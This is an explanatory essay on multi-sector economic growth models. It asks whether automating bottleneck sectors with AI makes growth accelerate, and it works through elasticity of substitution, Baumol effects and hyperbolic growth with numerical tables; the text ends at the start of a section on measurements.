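# Does Automating Bottleneck Sectors Make Economic Growth Accelerate? Multi-Sector Models and the Evidence

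## What it means for output to grow faster than exponentially

A multi-sector growth model divides an economy into sectors, such as farming, chip making and nursing, each with its own output and rate of productivity growth. The sectors usually depend on one another. A hospital can buy scanners and software that improve every year, but it still needs someone to turn patients over in bed. When a sector improves slowly and the rest of the economy cannot do without it, extra output elsewhere adds less and less to total output. Economists call the slow sector a bottleneck, or the binding sector.

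Suppose machines take over the work of the bottleneck sector. For example, nursing robots might become cheap and keep improving as computers have. Total output would rise, but the effect on its growth rate is much less clear. The growth rate may rise once and stay at the new level, or it may keep rising because a richer economy builds more machines and funds more research, and so reaches the next bottleneck sooner.

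The world economy has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900 (Davidson 2021, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*). At that rate it doubles every 20 to 30 years, whereas at 30 percent a year it would double every two or three.

### Four outcomes

The mildest outcome is a level effect, in which output climbs to a higher path and then grows at its old rate. If an economy normally grows at 2 percent a year and automation makes it 20 percent richer over a decade than it would otherwise have been, growth runs at nearly 4 percent during that decade and then falls back to 2. From that decade alone, this would be hard to distinguish from a growth effect, in which the percentage growth rate rises permanently. The Industrial Revolution is the usual example of a growth effect. Trammell and Korinek (2023) observe in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that labour-augmenting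 technology in the developed world has since advanced at a fairly steady 2 percent or so a year.

Output grows exponentially when its percentage growth rate is constant, whether high or low. If the rate keeps rising, growth is super-exponential. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) distinguishes two cases that popular writing about a "singularity" tends to conflate. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output reaches infinity at a finite date, and the standard example is hyperbolic growth.

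One equation covers most of this ground. Let y be output, and let

dy/dt = k · y^(1+e)

where k sets the general speed and e measures how strongly the size of the economy feeds back into its growth. Dividing by y gives the growth rate, k · y^e. With e at zero the rate is k whatever the size of the economy, which is exponential growth. With e below zero the rate falls as the economy gets bigger. With e above zero it rises, and the solution is

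y(t) = (y₀^(−e) − e·k·t)^(−1/e)

where y₀ is output at the start. The term in brackets shrinks to zero at the date t* = 1/(e·k·y₀^e), and there output is infinite.

If automation doubles k once, the effect depends on the strength of the feedback, e. If e is −0.5, output eventually becomes four times as high as it would have been, but its growth rate still approaches 2/t, as it would without the automation. If e is zero, the growth rate doubles permanently. If e is 1, output reaches infinity in half the time. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, write the equation with a single exponent c in place of 1+e and interpret c as returns to scale. If doubling every input that the economy can accumulate more than doubles output, c is above 1 and growth is hyperbolic.

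The power equation leaves out the Type I explosion, because any e above zero, however small, makes y reach infinity in finite time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces this to the choice of equation. Ord writes about the capability of AI systems, but the same mathematics applies to output. If the growth rate rises with the logarithm of y, so that dy/dt is proportional to y·log(y), y grows faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time. Ord suggests this could happen if y counts AI researchers and each one contributes in proportion to the logarithm of their total number, because they learn a little from one another's work.

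The table shows how many years each successive doubling of output takes on four paths, all of which start at a growth rate of 3 percent.

| Path | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = −0.5 | 27.6 | 39.1 | 55.2 | 78.1 | Growth rate falls toward zero |
| e = 0 (exponential) | 23.1 | 23.1 | 23.1 | 23.1 | Growth rate stays at 3 percent |
| Rate rises with log(y) | 17.6 | 11.4 | 8.5 | 6.8 | Growth rate rises without limit, no infinity |
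| e = 1 (hyperbolic) | 16.7 | 8.3 | 4.2 | 2.1 | Infinity after 33.3 years |

On the hyperbolic path, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into 33.3 years. Doublings also get shorter on the logarithmic path, but too slowly for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. The hundredth doubling comes in about year 142 and the thousandth in about year 218.

The two super-exponential paths are hard to tell apart early on because their first doublings come less than a year apart. The hyperbolic economy's growth averages a little over 4 percent until its first doubling, which might look like an ordinary period of strong growth, and does not reach 30 percent until year 30. Past growth figures are therefore weak evidence about which path an economy is on.

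The phrase "explosive growth" also causes confusion because it has two meanings. Davidson, like Erdil and Besiroglu, uses it to mean that world output grows by 30 percent a year or more. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean super-exponential growth. An economy that grew at a steady 30 percent forever would meet only the first definition. The hyperbolic economy in the table meets the second from the start, but its growth rate stays below 30 percent for thirty years.

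### Why an infinity is no forecast

Ord doubts that anyone who works with these equations expects a real quantity to become infinite. They typically expect the model to stop matching reality some time before t*. An exponential curve often describes the early part of a process that later levels off, like a population filling an island, and a hyperbola can do the same. Even if the hyperbola fits for only a short time, it is a useful model of that period if it covers a huge range of output.

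A more specific reason to expect a breakdown is that feedback takes time. Someone has to design a better machine, build it and put it to work before it can help with the next one. Ord illustrates this with a toy model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Digital researchers double the speed of computers in two years. Because they then run twice as fast, they take one year for the next doubling and six months for the one after that, and the speed becomes infinite after four years. This requires the time for each round of feedback to shrink toward zero. Ord proves that if every round takes at least some fixed amount of time, even a minute, growth cannot reach infinity in finite time, however large the gain from each round, though it can still be super-exponential. So when a growth model yields a singularity in a particular year, it is sensible to conclude that something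 missing from the model has to take over before then.

### Sectors, tasks and the elasticity of substitution

The exponent e summarizes a whole economy in one number. To find out what determines e, economists have to specify how the parts of the economy combine. Some models combine sectors. Others combine tasks, meaning units of work that either people or machines can do, and treat a sector as a bundle of tasks. The mathematics is the same, and Aghion and colleagues switch between the two interpretations.

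The usual tool is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function, or CES. For two inputs X₁ and X₂ it is

Y = (a₁·X₁^ρ + a₂·X₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weights a₁ and a₂ reflect the importance of each input. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. Each additional input adds a term.

Left and right shoes are the extreme case, with σ at zero. A thousand left shoes and one right shoe make only one pair. For any other σ below 1, more of one input helps a little, but the other input sets a ceiling on output. At σ equal to 1 (the Cobb-Douglas case, Y = X₁^a₁ · X₂^a₂), the ceiling disappears. Some of each input is still necessary, but enough of one can make up for any scarcity of the other. The following example uses equal weights and starts from one unit of each input and one unit of output.

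| σ | Output when X₁ rises to 100 | Output when X₁ is unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (shoes) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | Unlimited |
| 2 | 30 | Unlimited |

Raising σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, from 0.5 to 1 matters far more than raising it from 1 to 2. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call tasks "weak links" when σ is below 1. In such an economy, a limited supply of any one task keeps total output finite, even with unlimited amounts of all the others.

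Cost shares also behave differently when σ is above 1 than when it is below 1. An input's cost share is the fraction of total spending that goes to it. In competitive markets, it also equals the percentage by which output rises when the input rises by 1 percent. In the table's economy, both inputs begin with a share of one half. With σ at 1, the shares never change. With σ at 0.5, making X₁ a hundred times as plentiful cuts its share to 1 percent and raises the scarce input's share to 99 percent. Spending then shifts toward whatever improves slowly, which pulls total growth toward the slow rate. Economists call this the Baumol effect.

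### Automation as a switch from labour to capital

In these models, automation means only that capital, such as machines, software or computing power, takes over a task that people used to do. Farmers once tilled the soil by hand, later with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor, but the task is still tilling. Jones and Tonetti treat tasks as complements, but capital and labour as perfect substitutes within each task, so a firm uses whichever is cheaper per unit of work.

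Suppose a warehouse worker costs $30 an hour and sorts 100 parcels in that time, or 30 cents a parcel. A sorting machine costs $15 an hour. If it sorts 40 parcels an hour, it costs more per parcel than the worker. At 50 parcels an hour it also costs 30 cents a parcel, and the firm switches. The firm saves nothing at first, but when the machine sorts 200 parcels an hour, the cost falls to 7.5 cents a parcel. Jones and Tonetti prove more generally that if machines improve smoothly, the switch itself adds nothing to productivity, and automation's benefit comes from moving a task from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines.

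For long-run growth, the more important difference between capital and labour is that an economy can turn part of this year's output into machines that raise next year's output, but it cannot turn output into adult workers in the same way. As long as people are essential, a shortage of them limits what extra machines can add. That limit disappears if machines can do all the work. In Trammell and Korinek's simplest version, robots substitute perfectly for people and each robot can build a fixed number of new robots a year. Output then grows exponentially with no technical progress at all. If the number that each robot can build also rises, growth becomes super-exponential, which is a Type I explosion. A fixed input such as land can undo this. If σ between land and everything else is 1, growth settles back to a constant rate, though a higher one than before.

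When automation is partial, σ determines whether a single wave of it changes only the level of output or also its long-run growth rate. Suppose σ equals 1, machines do a fraction α of the tasks, and technology improves at rate g. Output per person then grows in the long run at g/(1 − α), because some of the extra output from better technology goes into more machines, which raise output again. With g at 1 percent, raising α from one third to two thirds permanently lifts growth from 1.5 to 3 percent.

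If σ is 0.5 instead, output approaches a ceiling proportional to 1/(1 − α)² as machines accumulate, because the remaining tasks still need human labor. Automating half of those tasks raises the ceiling fourfold. Growth rises above g while the economy approaches the new ceiling, then returns to g. To keep growth above g, the economy must automate more of the remaining tasks every year, so the pace of automation matters as much as its extent.

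The gap is wider still for hyperbolic growth, which in these models depends on machines doing research. Aghion and colleagues find that when σ is 1, hyperbolic growth can begin while people still do a good share of the work. When σ is below 1, machines must do every research task, though people can still make the goods.

### Where the argument comes from

Baumol argued in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967) that sectors which improve slowly take up more and more of the economy. Joseph Zeira's 1998 model treated automation as a switch from labour to capital, with σ equal to 1. It implied that growth and capital's share of income should both have risen as automation spread, but both were roughly stable for most of the twentieth century. Aghion and colleagues combined the two ideas by setting σ below 1, so that automation raises capital's share while the falling price of automated goods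 lowers it.

Two papers from 2026 set out the main positions in the current dispute. Jones and Tonetti fit a model of this kind to American data since 1950 and find that growth does accelerate, but that weak links make the acceleration "remarkably slow". Davidson and colleagues model several fields of research that speed one another up. In their simulation, full automation of software research plus 5 percent automation elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years. In both papers, automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes only after machines have taken over the last weak links, while Davidson and colleagues argue that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough.

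## One fast sector and one slow sector

An economy needs at least two sectors to have a bottleneck. In 1967, Baumol used a two-sector model to explain why large American cities kept running short of money, even under reforming mayors who set out to cut waste. Cities spent most of their budgets on schools, police, hospitals and social services, where productivity had little room to rise. Baumol predicted that these services would keep getting more expensive as long as productivity kept rising in the rest of the economy.

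The model starts from a difference between sectors in the role of labour. Someone who buys an air conditioner doesn't know or care how many hours of work went into it, so its maker can cut those hours year after year. In teaching or live music, the customer is paying for the work itself. A half-hour horn quintet takes five musicians a combined two and a half hours to perform, and the audience would object to cutting that time. Baumol acknowledged that the difference was one of degree. Broadcasting, for example, had already produced close substitutes for live performance, with very large gains in productivity.

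### How the slow sector pulls down the average

Suppose output per worker grows at rate g_F in the fast sector and g_S in the slow one. Labour is the only input, and the size of the workforce is constant. Workers can change sectors freely, so both sectors pay the same wage.

In competitive markets, the price of each good equals the wage divided by output per worker. Because the wage is the same in both sectors, the slow good's price rises relative to the fast good's at the rate g_F − g_S.

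Buyers respond to the change in price. When the slow good's relative price rises by 1 percent, they buy σ percent less of it relative to the fast good, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. Relative spending on the slow good, which is price times quantity, therefore rises by about 1 − σ percent. If s_F is the fast sector's cost share, its odds are s_F/(1 − s_F), so equal shares mean odds of 1. These odds fall at the rate (1 − σ)(g_F − g_S):

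s_F/(1 − s_F) = (starting odds) · e^(−(1−σ)(g_F − g_S)t)

Ngai and Pissarides (2004) derive the same relationship between any two sectors in *Structural Change in a Multi-Sector Model of Growth*, whose model can have any number of sectors.

All revenue goes to wages in this model, so each sector's share of workers equals its share of spending. A sector with 30 percent of spending, for example, has 30 percent of the workers.

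Total growth is the average of the two sectors' output growth, weighted by their cost shares. A sector's output can grow because its workers become more productive or because it gains workers. The gains and losses of workers cancel out in the total, since everyone who joins one sector has left the other and the cost shares equal the shares of workers. That leaves only the productivity terms:

g = s_F·g_F + (1 − s_F)·g_S

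Baumol worked out the extreme case, in which the two goods stay in fixed proportions (σ = 0) and the slow sector does not improve at all. Total growth is then r/(1 + K·e^(rt)), where r is the fast sector's growth rate and K is the initial number of slow-sector workers per fast-sector worker. The fraction multiplying r is the fast sector's share of the workforce, so this is the same weighted average with g_S set to zero. If r is 5 percent and the sectors start with equal workforces, growth falls from 2.5 percent to 0.4 percent in 50 years and then approaches zero.

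In these formulas, the shares change only because prices change. Baumol also thought that as people get richer, they want proportionally more of some slow-sector services, such as higher education, which would strengthen the drag on growth.

### A worked example

Suppose the fast sector improves at 5 percent a year and the slow sector at 0.5 percent, and each starts with half of all spending. Total growth starts at 2.75 percent. With σ at 0.3, the ratio of fast-sector to slow-sector spending falls at 0.7 × 4.5 = 3.15 percent a year. The fast sector's share of spending is 17 percent after 50 years and 4 percent after 100. The table gives total growth for this and three other values of σ, with continuous compounding.

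| σ | Growth at start | After 50 years | After 100 years | In the long run | Output after 100 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.75% | 0.93% | 0.55% | 0.5% | 3.3 |
| 0.3 | 2.75% | 1.27% | 0.68% | 0.5% | 4.2 |
| 1 | 2.75% | 2.75% | 2.75% | 2.75% | 15.6 |
| 2 | 2.75% | 4.57% | 4.95% | 5% | 75 |

Over the century, productivity in the fast sector rises 148-fold. With σ at 0.3, total output rises only about fourfold, and 96 percent of workers end up in the slow sector. People are much better off than at the start, consuming 12 times as much of the fast good and about 3 times as much of the slow one. But the fast good is now so cheap that further productivity gains in making it add almost nothing to total output. However long the fast sector keeps improving, output never exceeds 2.7 times what it would have been if both sectors had improved at 0.5 percent a year. The permanent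 difference in growth rates between the sectors therefore has only a level effect on total output.

Most of the slowdown comes early. Ngai and Pissarides show that average productivity growth changes at a rate equal to −(1 − σ) times the variance of the sectors' growth rates, weighted by their cost shares. In the example with σ at 0.3, growth initially falls by 0.035 percentage points a year. By year 50 it is falling by 0.02 points a year, because one sector accounts for most of the economy and the variance has shrunk.

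At σ = 1 the drag disappears, because buyers cut back on the slow good just enough to keep its share of spending at one half. At σ = 2 they cut back much further, and its output falls by 96 percent over the century. Baumol thought hand-made furniture and large, stately houses had shrunk to a small luxury trade in much the same way. Total growth in this case rises from 2.75 percent toward 5 percent, the fast sector's own rate, although neither sector improves any faster than before. Growth can therefore accelerate for a hundred years without any feedback, just because spending moves toward the fast sector, but it cannot exceed that sector's rate.

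### Automating the slow sector

If machines take over the slow sector's work, its productivity can start to grow as fast as the machines improve. Jones and Tonetti attribute this gain to automation. The two-sector model doesn't include machines, but a change in g_S can represent the gain. Suppose that σ is 0.3 and that the slow sector's productivity begins to grow at 5 percent in year 50.

Total growth jumps from 1.3 percent to 5 percent and stays there. Both sectors now grow at 5 percent, so the average is 5 percent whatever their weights, and σ no longer affects growth. Relative prices stop changing, and the formerly slow sector keeps its 83 percent of spending. Output now doubles every 14 years, compared with 55 at the previous rate. The later the automation comes, the larger the jump, because the slow sector's share of spending has had longer to rise. Automation would have added 2.25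 percentage points to growth in year 0 and would add 4.3 in year 100.

Suppose the machines were even better, and the slow sector began to improve at 8 percent. Growth would jump to 7.5 percent in year 50 and then fall gradually toward 5 percent, because the original fast sector would now be the bottleneck. As long as σ is below 1, total growth approaches the slower of the two rates.

The result also depends on automation continuing to raise the slow sector's productivity. If automation doubled that productivity once and the sector then went back to improving at 0.5 percent a year, the gap between the two sectors would return to where it stood about 15 years earlier. Growth would recover from 1.3 percent to 1.6 percent and then decline again.

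Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, study a one-time change of this sort. They divide the European Union's economy into a market sector and tax-funded public services, with σ below 1 between them. Unlike Baumol, they include capital, which firms can rent at a fixed world price. In their main scenario, capital takes over a further 5 percent of tasks in the market sector and 2.5 percent in public services, and automating a task initially cuts its cost by 20 percent. Output rises by 12 percent if public services keep up with what people want. The model compares two states of the economy and has no growth rate, so the 12 percent can only be a change in the level of output.

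They find that public services' share of spending rises very little, increasing the budget deficit by less than 0.1 percent of value added, which is consistent with a Baumol drag that compounds over decades. They also find that public services become relatively more expensive even when automation advances equally in both sectors, because automation raises wages throughout the economy and public services use more labour. Automating a labour-intensive sector at the same pace as the rest may therefore not stop its relative cost from rising.

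### Removing a bottleneck and creating a feedback

Once the slow sector is automated, growth in the two-sector model cannot exceed 5 percent. The economy gets richer, but its wealth doesn't affect how quickly either sector improves. For the growth rate to keep rising, greater wealth must speed up that improvement. In the models that Erdil and Besiroglu review, higher output pays for more inputs, including research, and these inputs raise output more than proportionally.

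To add such a feedback to the example, suppose that once the slow sector has caught up, every doubling of output makes both sectors improve a tenth faster, because a richer economy funds more research. Growth rises from 5 percent to 5.5 percent after one doubling and 6.05 percent after two. The first doubling takes 13.2 years, the second 12.0 and the third 10.9. This is the hyperbolic equation with a small e (about 0.14), and output reaches infinity after 145 years. For the first decade, though, this economy would look much like one that had settled at 5 percent.

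The feedback also has to be strong enough to make growth accelerate. The self-copying robots in Trammell and Korinek's simplest model create a feedback loop, but growth stays at a constant rate unless the robots improve.

Feedback alone cannot sustain acceleration either. Suppose it operates only within the fast sector, while the slow sector continues to improve at 0.5 percent and σ stays at 0.3. The fast sector's productivity might explode, and total growth would surge for a while. But even with unlimited supplies of the fast good, output could not exceed 2.7 times the path set by the slow sector, so growth would eventually return to 0.5 percent. When σ is below 1, sustained acceleration requires both the removal of the bottleneck and feedback that reaches the formerly slow sector.

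People arguing about bottlenecks and people arguing about acceleration can therefore be addressing different questions. Showing that AI could automate nursing or construction gives a reason to expect a higher growth rate. Concluding that the rate will then keep rising requires a separate claim about machines or research.

### What two sectors leave out

The sectors in Baumol's model sell only to consumers, but in reality the slow sector also buys machines from the fast one. Baumol left capital out to keep the exposition simple and considered the omission harmless. Ngai and Pissarides include it and find that growth need not fall to zero. Suppose that σ is below 1, capital earns a third of income in both sectors, and the fast sector makes all the machines. Suppose also that total factor productivity (output growth not explained by measured labour and capital) grows 5 percent a year in the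 fast sector and 0.5 percent in the slow one. Their equations then imply that consumption growth falls toward 3 percent a year, compared with 0.5 percent in the labour-only model. It stays higher because slow-sector workers get more and better equipment every year, even though their own methods hardly improve. If the slow sector's productivity growth also rises to 5 percent, consumption growth rises to 7.5 percent and again stays constant.

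Slow sectors sell to other firms as well as to consumers, and Nicholas Oulton argued in 2001 that this could overturn Baumol's prediction of stagnation. Ngai and Pissarides note that cost shares change so slowly that measured American growth since 1929 looks almost the same whether or not the price index reflects the shift between sectors.

The model also takes both productivity rates and the date of automation as given, though its treatment of wages suggests that the date should depend on the economy. Wages rise with productivity in the fast sector, so the slow sector's labour becomes steadily more expensive relative to the fast sector's products, including machines. Trammell and Korinek point out that if machines able to do all work can be built at some cost, rising wages will eventually make them profitable. A bottleneck therefore creates a growing incentive to remove it, although people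 may not find a way to do so.

Finally, the example has only one bottleneck, so removing it ends the constraint on the whole economy at once. Aghion and colleagues describe growth as limited by whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve", which in an actual economy includes many kinds of work. Automating nursing would still leave construction, teaching and the courts as bottlenecks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth accelerates only once automation has removed the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains. The two-sector model cannot show that delay because it has only one weak link.

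## What changes with many sectors

Suppose an economy has four sectors. Nursing improves at 0.5 percent a year, construction at 1 percent, teaching at 1.5 percent and manufacturing at 5 percent. If σ, the elasticity of substitution, is below 1, total growth drifts toward the slowest of these rates, so nursing is the binding sector. If automation raises nursing's rate to 5 percent, construction becomes the binding sector and growth drifts toward 1 percent instead. Automating construction in the same way raises the long-run growth rate to 1.5 percent. Automating teaching as well raises it to 5 percent, a gain of 3.5 percentage points, compared with half a point from each earlier step.

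The order of automation also matters, because the gain from removing one bottleneck depends on which others remain. Automating teaching first would make people richer for a while, but nursing would still keep the long-run growth rate at 0.5 percent.

### Making part of the economy infinitely productive

Jones and Tonetti put a number on this by taking automation to its extreme. They suppose that machines become infinitely productive at some of the economy's work and that nothing else changes. Let X₁ be the output of the automated part and X₂ the output of the rest. The CES production function, written without its outer exponent, is

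Y^ρ = a₁·X₁^ρ + a₂·X₂^ρ, with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

In competitive markets, each term on the right, divided by Y^ρ, equals that part's cost share. Call the automated part's share s, which leaves 1 − s for the rest. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so X₁^ρ shrinks to zero as X₁ grows without limit. The other term does not change. Y^ρ therefore falls to a fraction 1 − s of its old value and, because ρ is negative, output rises:

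new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

For a small sector, the proportional gain is roughly s·σ/(1 − σ), where s is the sector's cost share. This equals s when σ = 0.5 and is smaller when σ is lower.

Software is about 2 percent of American GDP. Unlimited free software would therefore raise GDP by about 2 percent if σ is 0.5, and by about 0.9 percent if σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. They also consider the larger case of all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do with a computer. Labour receives about two thirds of GDP, and they assume that half of this pays for cognitive work, so s is one third. With σ at 0.3, they report a gain of 18 percent, though the formula gives about 19 percent.

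The result is very sensitive to σ. The same automation of cognitive work raises output by 14 percent at σ = 0.25, 50 percent at 0.5 and 238 percent at 0.75. Jones has since moved toward lower values. In one illustration from his article, AI replaces half of all economic inputs and raises GDP by only 19 percent, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published the article. The formula gives 19 percent if σ is 0.2.

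Each of these gains is a level effect. Jones and Tonetti's slides *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) state two assumptions behind the calculation, that the set of automated tasks is fixed and that automation does nothing for research. With the slides' value of σ = 0.5, the gain from automating cognitive work is 50 percent. If that gain arrived over a decade, annual growth would be about 4 percentage points higher, allowing for compounding, and would then return to its old rate.

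### What the freed workers do

The formula also assumes that the inputs of every other sector stay fixed. So when machines take over one third of the economy, the formula treats the people who used to do that work as contributing nothing afterwards.

Suppose instead that they move to the remaining sectors. If workers were originally spread across the economy in proportion to spending, a third of them are now free, and each remaining sector can have 1.5 times as many as before. Under constant returns to scale, 1.5 times the inputs produce 1.5 times the output. The total gain is then 1.19 × 1.5, or about 1.78. In general, moving the freed workers multiplies output by a further 1/(1 − s), which adds 1 to the exponent:

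new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(1/(1−σ))

The 18 percent thus becomes about 78 percent. This is a calculation from the formula, and Jones and Tonetti do not report it, but it can be checked against a result that Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives for AI research. In Tadepalli's model, L researchers can each work on any task, and machines can do a fraction α of the tasks. Even with unlimited computing power, research output cannot exceed

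L/(1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

Tadepalli calls this the human-bottleneck bound. With no automation, output is L. With a third of tasks automated and σ at 0.3, the bound is 1.78 times L, which matches the calculation. Erdil and Besiroglu reach the same formula for the whole economy, in terms of ρ.

The two exponents differ most when σ is very low. At σ = 0, where goods are useful only in pairs, like left and right shoes, the first exponent is zero, so even infinite productivity in half of the economy adds nothing. The second exponent is 1, because people who no longer have to make left shoes can make right ones. When workers can move in this way and a fraction f of the work cannot be sped up, output can rise by a factor of at most 1/f. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, from a 1967 paper on parallel processors. The LessWrong essay *AI's most important number has never been measured* applies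 it to professional work. If a quarter of a job stays as slow as before, AI can make the whole job at most four times as fast.

Neither exponent fits Jones and Tonetti's cognitive case exactly. The 78 percent figure holds only if former analysts and programmers can do any of the remaining work, but machines and buildings do half of that work (by cost). Suppose the freed workers double the manual workforce and do manual work as well as anyone else, while the capital stock stays the same. With σ at 0.3, output then rises by about 48 percent. The real figure would be lower at first, because retraining an accountant as an electrician takes time, and could be higher later if the economy builds more equipment for its larger manual workforce.

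The fixed-input formula is therefore a reasonable guide to the first few years after a sudden change, but a poor one to the following decades. In their full growth model, Jones and Tonetti do let workers move, and automating a further 1 percent of the tasks that people still do raises labour productivity by 1/(1 − σ) percent, which matches the second exponent. Their warm-up calculation, which is the part people quote, makes bottlenecks look tighter than the full model does.

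### Ten equal sectors

Suppose an economy has ten sectors that each receive 10 percent of spending, and machines become infinitely productive in one sector after another. The table shows output as a multiple of its starting level.

| Sectors automated | σ = 0.3, inputs fixed | σ = 0.3, workers move | σ = 0.5, inputs fixed | σ = 0.5, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.16 | 1.11 | 1.23 |
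| 5 | 1.35 | 2.69 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 2.68 | 26.8 | 10 | 100 |
| 10 | Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited |

In every column, automating the ninth sector multiplies output by as much as automating the first five together. A sector that receives a tenth of spending at the start receives half when only two are left to automate, because the automated sectors' products have become free. Automating it late therefore raises output far more than automating it early, even though the machines and the work are the same.

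The exponent determines how large the gains are before every link is strengthened. Jones remarks that making 17 of 20 links infinitely strong "can have modest effects". At σ = 0.3, output would rise 2.3-fold with inputs fixed and 15-fold if workers moved. Spread over thirty years, even the smaller gain would add about 2.7 percentage points a year to growth, more than doubling America's usual rate of 2 percent. The gains would be modest only if σ were very low, the freed workers found little to do, or strengthening the 17 links took a very long time.

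Real machines will not be infinitely productive, but this hardly matters until the last sector is automated. If σ = 0.5, inputs are fixed, and machines do 100 times as much work as the people they replace, automating five sectors raises output 1.98-fold instead of 2-fold, and automating nine raises it 9.2-fold instead of 10-fold. Automating the tenth raises output to 100 times its starting level, where the machines' own productivity limits it. Erdil and Besiroglu make a similar point: if AI never added more than nine times the existing input to any task, output could rise at most tenfold, even with every task automated.

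The "unlimited" in the bottom row also depends on the list of ten being complete. Conversable Economist notes that AI will not create more land or natural resources. In the blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor criticizes Jones and Tonetti's slow timetable but still expects weak links, such as energy supply, after machines can do all the necessary human work. If energy is an eleventh sector that machines cannot expand quickly, automating the other ten moves the bottleneck there, and output stays finite. This limit may be far looser than the human ones. How loose it is depends on how much more energy the economy can produce, and very little on σ between different kinds of human work.

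### Growth that rises for decades and then stops rising

So far, each removal has raised the level of output in a single jump. The next example shows how a sequence of removals affects the growth rate, using the rates of improvement from the two-sector example. All ten sectors initially improve at 0.5 percent a year. One sector is automated at the start of each decade and improves at 5 percent a year from then on. Workers can move freely between sectors, and σ is 0.3. Total growth is again the average of the sectors' rates, weighted by their cost shares.

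The table gives average growth in selected decades, with continuous compounding. In the last column, machines never take over the tenth sector.

| Decade | Growth if all ten sectors are automated | Growth if the tenth never is |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 3rd | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 5th | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 7th | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 9th | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| 10th | 5.0% | 3.6% |
| 15th | 5.0% | 1.9% |
| 20th | 5.0% | 0.9% |

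Growth rises every decade for ninety years, by larger steps toward the end. This economy has no feedback effects. Machines arrive on a fixed schedule and their rate of improvement never rises, so the increase in growth comes entirely from more sectors joining the fast group. Once the tenth sector has joined, growth stays at 5 percent.

Growth rises from 0.95 percent in year 0 to 4.0 percent in year 80, and after that it gains only one more percentage point. An economist living in year 80 could easily mistake the acceleration for the approach to a singularity. Output has risen 4.7-fold by then, and fitting the hyperbolic equation to the figures for years 0 and 80 gives a feedback exponent e of about 0.93, which implies infinite output 27 years later.

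The economist could not tell the two columns apart either. If the tenth sector cannot be automated, growth peaks in the ninth decade and then falls back toward 0.5 percent over roughly the next century. The ninety years of rising growth are then a level effect, which leaves output 26.8 times as high as it would have been without automation. This is the ceiling in the previous table for nine automated sectors when workers can move.

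Jones and Tonetti find the same ambiguity in a model with many small tasks. If people must always do 5 percent of the tasks, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at them. If machines can do everything by some date, growth explodes. If people's share of the tasks shrinks toward zero but never reaches it, growth explodes in some of their examples but not in others. When they simulate these three futures from historical rates of automation, the paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years.

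Tadepalli's definition of an intelligence explosion rules out temporary surges. It requires that each 1 percent rise in the level of technology keeps raising the growth rate by at least some fixed percentage, however advanced the technology already is. Applied to output, the ten-sector economy seems to pass this test for ninety years and then fails it, because its growth rate no longer depends on output. The test is stricter than super-exponential growth. A growth rate that rises with the logarithm of output is super-exponential but still fails, because each further 1 percent of output raises it by an ever smaller percentage.

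In a two-sector model, only one bottleneck can be removed, so growth jumps once, and nobody would extrapolate that jump into a continuing acceleration. Sorting a real economy into fixed "automated" and "not yet automated" sectors doesn't fix the model, because growth rises as work moves from one group to the other, and fixed groups leave out that movement.

A temporary surge can still be enormous. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if σ is 0.5 and machines take over all but a tenth of the work, output rises 100-fold, even though the work people still do limits it. That growth would average about 30 percent a year over 18 years, which is their threshold for explosive growth, or just under 10 percent a year over 50 years. They add that nobody has good evidence on how much work would be hard to automate cheaply, and they see no obvious reason within this argument why it should be less than a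 quarter. If it were a quarter, output would rise 16-fold.

Removing several bottlenecks in succession can also barely change the growth rate. In the ten-sector economy, growth slips from 0.95 to 0.84 percent during the first decade because spending shifts away from the sector that has just become fast, and the next removal has to make up for that before it can add anything. If the removals came a century apart instead of a decade, growth would average between 0.6 and 0.8 percent in each of the first five centuries. This may partly explain why American income per person has grown at about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and semiconductors. Jones suggests that such inventions may have kept growth from slowing. If so, the steady 2 percent is evidence of how quickly people have removed bottlenecks in the past, and doesn't show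 what would happen if AI removed them several times as fast.

The removals need not follow a fixed schedule. In the example, the last sector's share of spending has grown from 10 percent to 28 percent by the time machines take it over, so the reward for automating it has nearly tripled. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti's model lacks any response to such rewards. In that model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task together, whereas in practice strong incentives would steer research toward the tasks that hold everything else back. That would bring the late, valuable removals forward and make growth rise more steeply, but the rise would not last longer because there are still only ten sectors to automate.

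## How easily sectors and tasks replace one another: the measurements

The value of removing a bottleneck depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, but everyday economic changes reveal little about it. The table shows why, using an economy with two equally important inputs, where one stays fixed and the other increases. Output starts at 1.

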